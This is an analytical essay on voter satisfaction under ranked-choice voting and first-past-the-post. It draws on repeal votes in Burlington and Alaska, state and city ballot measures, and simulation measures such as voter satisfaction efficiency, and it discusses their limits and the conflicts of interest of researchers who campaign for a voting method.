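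The repeal restored Burlington's earlier rule, not first-past-the-post. That rule required a runoff between the top two candidates if nobody reached 40%. Going by the 2009 rankings, Kiss would have faced Kurt Wright in the runoff and won, unless turnout or opinions had changed. Voters who were angry about Kiss's win therefore restored a rule under which he would probably also have won.

In 2021, 64% of Burlington voters chose to bring back ranked-choice voting for the city council, and the city has since extended it to mayoral elections. By 2021 the electorate had changed and Kiss had long since left office. The reversal suggests that the 2010 vote reflected the circumstances of the time more than a settled judgement, although it doesn't show that the earlier voters had changed their minds.

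Alaska has voted on much the same package three times in six years. In 2024, repeal failed by 743 votes, 160,973 to 160,230. Maguire (2024), in *Recount reaffirms Alaska voters’ retention of ranked choice voting and open primaries*, puts the number of ballots at almost 341,000, so nearly 20,000 people, more than 25 times the margin, recorded no valid vote on the question.

Party loyalty explains only part of that result. The Alaska Lieutenant Governor's office reported that Donald Trump won 54.5% of the state's vote on the same day, so the "no" side needed at least a few thousand Trump supporters even if everyone who did not vote for him voted to keep the system.

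In November 2026, the margin against repeal grew to eight points. Huang points out that "no" to repeal also did better than any statewide candidate. Peltola won her Senate race with just over 50%, so at least 3 or 4 percent of voters must have voted to keep the system while preferring someone else for the Senate. This is modest evidence that some people whose candidate lost still supported the system.

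The larger margin may reflect a change in who voted rather than growing support for ranked-choice voting among Alaskans. Trump was not on the ballot in 2026, and Democrats won the races for governor and the Senate. An electorate with more Democrats would have produced a bigger "no" vote even if nobody had changed their mind. A survey that interviewed the same people in both years could separate the two explanations.

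We also can't tell from the totals which part of the package people were voting on. *Alaska voters reject ranked-choice repeal after chaotic election* (Percival, 2026) reports that the 2026 measure would have restored party primaries and repealed rules meant to identify the sources of political donations. Someone who disliked ranking but wanted to know who paid for campaigns had to choose between repealing the first and keeping the second. The year's biggest controversy was about the primary, which had put a retired teacher named Dan Sullivan on the Senate ballot alongside the incumbent of the same name. In the 2024 poll, 56% liked being able to see several candidates from one party on the November ballot, so the primary probably won the system some votes and lost it others.

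### The defeats of November 2024

Alaska narrowly kept its system, but voters in other states rejected similar ones. *Report Explores Partisan Preferences Toward Ranked Choice Voting*, from the University of Illinois's Institute of Government and Public Affairs, lists failed ballot measures in six states that year. About 70% voted against the proposal in Idaho, 58% in Oregon, 54% in Colorado and 53% in Nevada, where voters had approved the change in 2022. Seventeen states had banned ranked-choice voting.

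These votes reveal little about how satisfied people are with ranked-choice results, because most of the voters had never seen one. The measures in Idaho, Colorado and Nevada also proposed a new primary open to all parties, so opponents of either change had a reason to vote no. Oregon's measure left party primaries in place, which makes it the clearest of the four tests of support for ranked-choice voting itself. It still lost heavily, so it is hard to attribute the defeats to the primary changes alone.

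In polls, by contrast, 55% of people with an opinion in the states with reform measures said they supported ranked-choice voting, and 64% supported nonpartisan primaries, according to FairVote's *Majority support ranked choice voting and more voter choice*. Leaving out the undecided inflates these figures, since people who are unsure about a ballot measure often vote against it. It is also easier to agree with an idea in a survey than to vote for a specific law after months of advertising.

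Money seems to have both helped and hurt the reformers. Brookings' *The future of the instant runoff election reform* (2024) reports that voters told exit pollsters they found the reform complicated and that rich interests from outside the state were paying for it. FairVote found that most people who saw radio or social media advertisements for the measures said they had voted yes, but that this was not true of those who saw the television advertisements. Because campaigns target likely supporters, neither finding shows what effect the advertising had.

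Ranked-choice voting has done much better in city votes. In November 2026, Longmont, Colorado, adopted it and Honolulu rejected it, while a measure in Irvine, California, was ahead in the early count. Sumpter (2026), in *A big night for ranked choice voting*, calculates that if Irvine's lead held, the method would have won 36 of the last 38 city votes. Campaigners start with cities where they expect to win, so this record overstates how likely a typical city would be to adopt it.

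FairVote's *Alaska votes to keep ranked choice voting* observes that the 2024 state measures tended to do best in areas that already used ranked-choice voting, and takes this to mean that voters like it once they have tried it. But most of those areas had adopted it by local referendum, so their voters were already more favourable than the rest of the state. A fairer test would compare each area's 2024 vote with its vote when it first adopted the method, and see whether support had risen more than in similar places that had never used it.

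## Satisfaction calculated from ballots and simulated voters

Pollsters have mostly asked voters about the ranked ballot and seldom about the winner. Some analysts try to calculate satisfaction with the outcome instead. One method is to count the ballots that named a winner or counted for a finalist. Another is to create simulated voters, set how much each one likes each candidate, and run thousands of elections to compare how satisfied the voters would be with the outcome under different voting rules.

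### Ballots that name a winner

In November 2026, voters in Washington, DC, chose two at-large council members from four candidates. Reisman reports, from preliminary results, that 96% of them "elected a candidate of their choice", meaning they ranked at least one of the two winners. Ninety percent ranked a winner first. The rest of the 96% were 6,465 people who ranked a losing candidate first and a winner lower.

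Officials stopped that count when two candidates remained, and both of them won. Every ballot still in the count therefore counted for a winner, so the 96% is the share of ballots that had not dropped out. Across the city's six ranked counts that day, just over 90% of ballots on average counted for a finalist, but the five neighbourhood commissioners, each elected to a single seat, won with 50% to 56% of the final-round votes. With a second seat, the runner-up's supporters also count as having elected a candidate of their choice, even if they like the candidates no better than before.

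The share also rises with the number of names on each ballot. The table shows how often a voter picking names at random from four candidates would include at least one winner.

| Names ranked | One seat | Two seats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 83% |
| 3 | 75% | 100% |

With four candidates for two seats, a voter who ranks two names leaves out both winners only by choosing the two losers, which is one of six possible pairs, and a voter who ranks three names always includes a winner. Griffiths (2026), in *In DC’s First Ranked Choice General Election, More Voters Had a Say*, notes that DC voters could already pick two council candidates under the old rule. The 96% should therefore be compared with the share who would have picked at least one winner with two votes, which may have been well above 90%.

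Ranking a candidate also doesn't necessarily mean approving of them, because people can rank a candidate they dislike to keep out one they dislike more. Wolk, Quinn and Ogren (2023), in *STAR Voting, equality of voice, and voter satisfaction*, point out that a voter's second choice may be as good as the favourite or almost as bad as the last choice. In Alaska's special election for the US House in August 2022, about 50% of voters ranked the winner, Mary Peltola, first or second. About 72% ranked Nick Begich first or second, yet he was eliminated first. Counting those rankings as approval would mean that Alaska rejected its most widely approved candidate. However, the 34,049 people who ranked Sarah Palin first and Begich second may have approved of him or only thought him less bad than Peltola, and their ballots would be the same in either case.

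FairVote's *With ranked choice voting, 17% more votes make a difference* uses a related measure, comparing the last two candidates' combined votes in the final round of each race with their combined first choices. Across more than 400 American races up to January 2024, the total grew by an average of 17%, or 30% in races that went beyond the first round. In Santa Fe's 2018 race for mayor, it grew by 51%, or about 6,700 voters. Because the percentage is relative to the finalists' first choices, those 6,700 people cast about a third of the final-round votes.

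FairVote calls these votes "meaningful" in the sense that they count in the last round, whether or not the voter likes the result. In Maine's 2018 congressional race, the two finalists gained 15,174 ballots between rounds, a rise of 5.7%, and 4,747 of those ballots went to the loser. The measure is also highest for the most divided electorates. San Francisco's 2019 race for mayor scores zero because London Breed won a majority of first choices. Maine's 2026 Democratic primary for governor, in which nobody had more than 27% of first choices, scores 82%, though more voters presumably got their favourite in San Francisco.

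### Voter satisfaction efficiency

To measure satisfaction with a winner, an analyst needs each voter's utility for each candidate, expressed as a number. Voter satisfaction efficiency (VSE) uses these numbers to score a voting method:

VSE = (average utility of the method's winner − average utility of a random candidate) ÷ (average utility of the best candidate − average utility of a random candidate)

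The best candidate is the one with the highest average utility among all voters. A method that always elects that candidate scores 1, one that does as well as choosing at random scores 0, and one that does worse has a negative score.

The statistician Jameson Quinn set out voter satisfaction efficiency (VSE) in an explainer for the Center for Election Science, a group that promotes approval voting. Earlier work used Bayesian regret, which is the average utility voters lose when a method fails to elect the best candidate. VSE is 1 minus the ratio of the method's regret to the regret of choosing a winner at random, so the two measures always rank methods in the same order. Quinn used the word "satisfaction" partly to distinguish how voters feel about a result from how much good the winner later does them.

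*Comparison of Public Choice Systems* (Weber, 1978) used nearly the same ratio long before it had its current name, calling it the "effectiveness" of a voting system. Weber gave each simulated voter a random utility for each candidate, independent of other voters' utilities. With m candidates, first-past-the-post then has an effectiveness of √(3m)/(m + 1), according to passages that endolith transcribed in *Some quotes from Weber (1978)*. This is 75% with three candidates and 50% with ten. The Borda count, which gives candidates points for each place on a ranked ballot, rises from 87% to 95% over the same range.

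Weber's figure is only 82% even with two candidates, when all these systems amount to majority rule. A vote shows which candidate someone prefers but not by how much, so a lukewarm majority can outvote a minority that cares strongly.

Merrill (1984) compared seven systems, including ranked-choice voting, using random utilities and spatial models. In a spatial model, voters and candidates have positions on one or more issues, and voters prefer the candidates nearest to them. First-past-the-post did badly, the Borda count did well, and ranked-choice voting was generally in between. Quinn's simulations, first published in 2017, added voters who cluster into groups with similar views and who may change their votes after seeing polls.

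### A worked example

Suppose that 100 voters have the following utilities for three candidates.

| Voters | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| 35 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| 25 | 3 | 10 | 6 |
| Average | 4.75 | 7.00 | 5.00 |

First-past-the-post elects A, who has 40 first choices. Ranked-choice voting eliminates B, whose 25 voters all prefer C to A, and C wins by 60 to 40. B has the highest average utility and is also the Condorcet winner, beating A by 60 to 40 and C by 65 to 35.

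A candidate chosen at random would have an average utility of 5.58, the mean of 4.75, 7.00 and 5.00. First-past-the-post therefore scores (4.75 − 5.58) ÷ (7.00 − 5.58), or about −0.59. Ranked-choice voting scores (5.00 − 5.58) ÷ (7.00 − 5.58), or about −0.41. Both rules do worse than choosing at random because neither elects the compromise candidate.

Now suppose that the first two groups give B a utility of 2 instead of 6. Every voter still ranks the candidates in the same order, so the ballots and both winners stay the same. But B's average falls to 4.00, which makes C the best candidate. The random average is 4.58, so first-past-the-post scores 0.4 and ranked-choice voting scores 1. B is still the Condorcet winner but would score −1.4.

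B is the best candidate if those 75 voters give B more than 3.33, and C is the best if they give B less. The ballots don't show which is true, so rankings alone cannot determine which winner would have satisfied voters most. Any cast vote record has this limit, even one that identifies a Condorcet winner.

A published VSE score covers thousands of elections. The researcher averages the utilities of the winner, the random candidate and the best candidate over all of them, then calculates the score from those averages. If the two versions of this example were equally common, first-past-the-post would score −0.36 and ranked-choice voting −0.09. Averaging the two versions' separate scores would instead give −0.09 and 0.29, respectively. The correct calculation gives more weight to the first version, in which choosing the wrong candidate reduces voters' utility more.

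### Simulated elections under the two rules

Wolk and colleagues simulated 10,000 electorates, each with six candidates and 5,001 voters. A Condorcet method and STAR voting had the highest VSE scores. In STAR voting, people score candidates from zero to five, and the two with the highest totals go to an automatic runoff. They also tested voters who consider candidates' chances of winning. Under first-past-the-post, these voters weigh how much they like each candidate against that candidate's chances in a simulated poll.

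This kind of strategy raised VSE under every method that rewarded it, including first-past-the-post. The worked example shows why. If B's 25 supporters think B has a 5% chance and A and C are equally likely to win, then by the formula that Wolk and colleagues use, these supporters should vote for C. First-past-the-post then elects C, as ranked-choice voting does, and its score in the first version rises from −0.59 to −0.41. A comparison that assumes honest voters under both rules can therefore make first-past-the-post look worse than it would be in use.

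Under ranked-choice voting, simulated voters did better by voting honestly than by following the same kind of poll-based strategy. Wolk and colleagues also measured the reward for a more specific tactic, in which voters rank or choose a stronger candidate ahead of their favourite. They switched voters to the tactic one at a time until the winner changed, then recorded what the last voter to switch gained or lost. A score of 100% would mean the tactic always replaced an average candidate with the voter's favourite. The tactic scored 14% under first-past-the-post and 3% under ranked-choice voting.

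*Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules* (Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman, 2015) uses 610 German surveys from 1977 to 2008, in which typically about 1,000 people rated well-known politicians. It treats the ratings as utilities and every possible set of three politicians in a survey as an election, which gives 126,637 elections. Its main measure is simpler than VSE: how often a rule elects the candidate with the highest total utility. When a rule elects someone else, the measure ignores how much lower that candidate's total utility is.

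With honest voters, first-past-the-post elected the highest-rated candidate in 90.3% of these elections, and ranked-choice voting did so in 94.5%. A method that elects the Condorcet winner, and uses ranked-choice voting when there is none, did so in 95.2%. Ranked-choice voting therefore achieved most of the Condorcet method's improvement over first-past-the-post.

The two rules differed much more in their resistance to strategy. In 22.5% of elections under first-past-the-post, some group of voters could have gotten a result they preferred by voting insincerely, compared with only 2.0% under ranked-choice voting. Green-Armytage and colleagues did not estimate how satisfied voters would be if they all used these opportunities. They note that strategy under first-past-the-post can raise or lower total utility, depending on whether the compromise candidate is better than the original winner.

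An older set of simulations covers the extreme case in which every voter is strategic. *Range voting produces the highest voter satisfaction index*, a page on a website that promotes scoring candidates on a numerical scale, gives both ranked-choice voting and first-past-the-post 39.07% in one model and 39.21% in another. Identical scores are expected if all voters exaggerate by putting one of the two front-runners first, because one front-runner then has a majority of first choices and no ballots transfer.

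That assumption is much more realistic for first-past-the-post than for ranked-choice voting. Quinn made a similar point about his own simulated strategic voters in *Simplified VSE graph* (2017), an online discussion. He thought all voters could plausibly be strategic under first-past-the-post, but that normal people would never think of the strategy his simulation used for ranked-choice voting. That strategy also assumed that nobody else was strategic, so it could elect a poor candidate when everyone followed it.

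| Measure | First-past-the-post | Ranked-choice voting |
|---|---|---|
| Elects the highest-rated candidate, honest voters (Green-Armytage and colleagues) | 90.3% | 94.5% |
| No group can gain from strategy (Green-Armytage and colleagues) | 77.5% | 98.0% |
| Reward for abandoning a favourite (Wolk and colleagues) | 14% | 3% |
| Satisfaction index, all voters exaggerating (*Range voting produces the highest voter satisfaction index*) | 39% | 39% |

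Mathematica, an American research company, judged first-past-the-post and ranked-choice voting more harshly. *A Head-to-Head Comparison of Alternative Voting Rules* (Zhang, Killewald and colleagues, 2025) used American survey data to simulate more than half a million Senate elections under eight rules. It measured resistance to spoilers and whether the winners were centrist, representative and preferred by majorities. Both rules came at the bottom on every measure, well below the Condorcet methods. The model did not include strategic voting, where ranked-choice voting does best in the other studies.

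The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy's *Empirical analysis of ranked choice voting methods* places ranked-choice voting among the best performers, alongside Condorcet methods. The paper examined real and simulated ballots and found that the two agreed in the overwhelming majority of real elections. Condorcet methods looked slightly better only in the simulations. Much of the paper's disagreement with Mathematica may therefore come from how often simulated electorates produce a Condorcet winner whom ranked-choice voting eliminates.

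### How moderate the winners are

In *Candidate Moderation Under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting*, McCune, Jones and colleagues (2026) show how much such results depend on assumptions about voters. They used the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of more than 50,000 Americans, to place voters in each state on a line from −0.5 (very liberal) to 0.5 (very conservative). In each simulated election, they picked a few voters at random as candidates and measured the winner's distance from the median voter, who has equal numbers of voters on each side.

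In the simplest version, everyone votes, ranks every candidate and knows exactly where the candidates stand. Other versions relax these assumptions. Some voters rank only candidates within 0.26 of their own position, which produces about as many ballots naming only one candidate as real ranked elections have. Some stay home unless a candidate is within 0.14 of their position. Others misjudge candidates' positions. The table gives the winner's average distance from the median voter across all states and DC, with four candidates and an electorate divided into liberal and conservative camps.

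| Voters' behaviour | First-past-the-post | Ranked-choice voting | Condorcet method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes and ranks everyone | 0.197 | 0.142 | 0.101 |
| Some leave distant candidates unranked | 0.197 | 0.148 | 0.144 |
| Some stay at home | 0.203 | 0.182 | 0.140 |
| Both, and some misjudge positions | 0.203 | 0.183 | 0.173 |

McCune and colleagues focus on the gap between ranked-choice voting and the Condorcet method, a gap that almost disappears when ballots are incomplete. The table also shows that ranked-choice winners are 28% closer to the median voter than first-past-the-post winners under the simplest assumptions, but only 10% closer under the most complicated ones.

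Abstention accounts for nearly all of that loss, since incomplete ballots have little effect on the ranked-choice winner. Abstention probably matters because voters with no candidate near them stay home when they might have helped a moderate beat someone on the other side. Real voters may turn out even when no candidate is near them. In a second set of simulations that kept a separate group of centrist voters, ranked-choice voting's advantage fell from 28% to 18%.

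Moderate winners do not necessarily satisfy voters more. Suppose half the voters are at −0.4 and half at 0.4. A candidate at 0 is 0.4 away from everyone. A candidate at 0.4 shares the position of half the voters and is 0.8 away from the rest, so the average distance is also 0.4. If dissatisfaction is proportional to distance, the two candidates do equally well. If it is proportional to the square of distance, average dissatisfaction is 0.16 with the centrist and 0.32 with the other candidate. Whether a moderate winner raises satisfaction in a polarised state therefore depends on how much more people mind a distant winner than a fairly distant one, which the survey does not measure.

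### Comparing one person's satisfaction with another's

All the utility-based scores add up different people's satisfaction. Many economists have doubted that this makes sense, because nobody can observe whether a 10 from one voter represents the same satisfaction as a 10 from another. In the second version of the worked example, C is the best candidate with an average of 5.00, and A has 4.75. If the 40 voters who prefer A feel everything just 7% more strongly than other voters who give the same scores, A's average rises to 5.03. First-past-the-post would then have elected the best candidate and ranked-choice voting would not, even though no ballot changed.

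Green-Armytage and colleagues reply that they are judging voting rules, not particular results. They don't need to discover the simulated voters' true utilities because they created them, and a rule that does well in many such electorates will probably do well in real ones. This is a good answer to the measurement problem, but it doesn't show that adding utilities is the right way to define the best candidate.

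One alternative is to rescale each voter's utilities so that the favourite always gets 1 and the least favourite 0. This treats voters equally, much as giving each person one vote does, but it ignores the possibility that some people care more than others. In Green-Armytage and colleagues' German data, rescaling changed which candidate had the highest total in 4.5% of elections, slightly more than the 4.2-point gap between first-past-the-post and ranked-choice voting.

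A difference of a few points is therefore no larger than the uncertainty about what the simulation should measure. Rescaling would not necessarily reverse the order of the two rules, since the disagreements need not occur in the same elections.

Quinn's more modest defence is that people can reject utilitarianism as a complete ethical theory and still agree that, all else being equal, more satisfaction is better than less, and satisfying many people is better than satisfying a few. That seems right when a change makes nearly everyone happier. But changing the winner of an election usually pleases some voters and disappoints others, so any judgment of the change has to weigh one group against the other. Counting one-on-one majorities avoids comparing how strongly voters feel, but only by treating slight and strong preferences as equal.

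VSE also assumes that voters' satisfaction depends only on who wins. Cerrone and McClintock's survey experiment suggests otherwise, because participants were less satisfied with ranked-choice results when the winner had come from behind. In the second version of the example, average satisfaction is a quarter of a point higher with C than with A. If seeing the first-choice leader lose lowered each voter's satisfaction by more than that, A would be the more satisfying winner.

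Researchers who favour other systems face the same difficulty. Zhang and colleagues warn that people may challenge the legitimacy of a winner who trails in first choices, and McCune and colleagues raise this concern about Condorcet methods in particular. With three candidates, whenever a Condorcet method and ranked-choice voting disagree, the Condorcet method elects the candidate with the fewest first choices. In the example, the compromise candidate, B, would take office with 25% of first choices, and many people would probably object.

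### Voter models and fixed candidates

Satisfaction scores can change with the model used to simulate voters. The simplest model, called impartial culture, gives every voter independent random preferences. All the candidates are then about equally popular, and majority preferences form cycles far more often than in real elections. Spatial models based on a single bell curve produce too few cycles, almost none. Quinn and his colleagues use clustered voters to get a result between the two.

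*Are Condorcet and minimax voting systems the best?* (2018) favours spatial models for simulations but observes that pure versions include candidates' differences on policy and not on "excellence". Voters in such a model never cross party lines to support a more honest or competent candidate. If many real voters do, a candidate far from the centre could be the most satisfying winner.

The choice of model can change the conclusions. A Condorcet method did much better in Quinn's simulation than in an earlier one by Warren Smith. In *Voter Satisfaction Efficiency*, Kearns (2017) asked why, and Quinn answered that his simulation had a more realistic range of elections. That may be true, but each modeller has to judge which elections are realistic.

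A rough comparison with real ballots suggests that Quinn's model produces too many of the elections in which ranked-choice voting performs worst. In almost half of his simulated elections, the Condorcet winner also led on first choices, so both ranked-choice voting and first-past-the-post would elect that candidate if voters were honest. In about 9%, the Condorcet winner would have come third among the three strongest candidates, and ranked-choice voting would probably eliminate them. In real American ranked-choice elections, the Condorcet winner has lost only about 1% of the time, even among races without a first-round majority.

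The best reply to this objection is to check which findings hold across several models. Wolk and colleagues repeated their simulations with impartial culture, with two and three issues, and with three, nine and twelve candidates, and reported broadly similar results. Green-Armytage and colleagues used six sources of preferences. The German surveys, American surveys and an eight-issue model gave very similar efficiency scores, but a one-issue model was an outlier. This is a reason for caution about McCune and colleagues' results, since they also reduce politics to a single dimension.

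The most consistent finding is that first-past-the-post performs poorly, although there are exceptions. In one of McCune and colleagues' more realistic comparisons, for example, it produced the most moderate winners of any method in Delaware. The size of its disadvantage is much less consistent, ranging from nothing when all voters exaggerate to more than a quarter of the distance from the median when everyone ranks every candidate.

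Nearly all these studies also keep the candidates fixed while changing the voting rule. Quinn acknowledges that VSE cannot measure how a voting method affects who runs or how they campaign. A simulation with six candidates may exaggerate vote splitting under first-past-the-post, since some of the six might not have run under that rule.

VSE scores from different candidate fields are not comparable either, because each score is relative to the candidates who ran. Under Weber's formulas, the effectiveness of first-past-the-post falls from 82% to 61% as the field grows from two candidates to six. But voters are more satisfied with the average winner in the larger field, because the best of six random candidates is usually much better than the best of two. The average winner is 0.77 standard deviations better than a typical candidate in a field of six, compared with 0.46 in a field of two.

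If ranked-choice voting attracts good candidates who would otherwise stay out, VSE leaves out that benefit. It also leaves out the harm if the extra candidates are weak, or if a longer ballot makes it harder for voters to learn about the serious contenders. Modellers could simulate candidates' decisions about whether to run, but they would need to guess at the candidates' ambition, money and knowledge of the polls.

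### Researchers who promote a method

Many of the people who calculate satisfaction also campaign for a voting method. Wolk runs the Equal Vote Coalition, which promotes STAR voting, and the 2023 paper discloses this. Equal Vote's website presents VSE as a measure of "accuracy", and the group's *Election Accuracy* calls it one of the most sophisticated and realistic models. FairVote, which campaigns for ranked-choice voting, publishes the figures on how many ballots count for a finalist. Both organisations use measures on which their preferred method does well.

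The choice of measure can matter more than any error in the calculations. A method that adds up honest ratings will do well on a test that adds up utilities. In the German data, choosing the candidate with the highest total rating scores 100% because the method and the test are the same calculation. But some group of voters could gain by voting strategically in 82% of those elections, so the assumption of honest ratings is hard to defend.

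Sightline, a think tank in the north-western United States, makes a related argument against methods based on scores or approval. Supporting a second candidate under these methods can make a voter's favourite lose, so in a race with three strong contenders many voters may support only their favourite. The ballots would then contain little more information than first-past-the-post ballots. In Wolk and colleagues' simulations, voters gained little by doing this under STAR, but real voters may be more cautious than the model assumes.

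Quinn and his colleagues have a reasonable defence against the charge of bias. He began the simulations before he became a serious supporter of STAR, and he had hoped they would favour a different family of methods. The team also published its code, so a sceptic can change the assumptions and rerun the simulations.

Supporters of STAR, range voting and Condorcet methods have all found that first-past-the-post does poorly with honest voters. Their conflicts of interest are less worrying here because they are rivals who agree, and none of them would gain from making ranked-choice voting look good beside first-past-the-post. They disagree much more about how ranked-choice voting compares with their own methods. On that question, tests on real ballots and models built by people with no method to promote deserve more weight.
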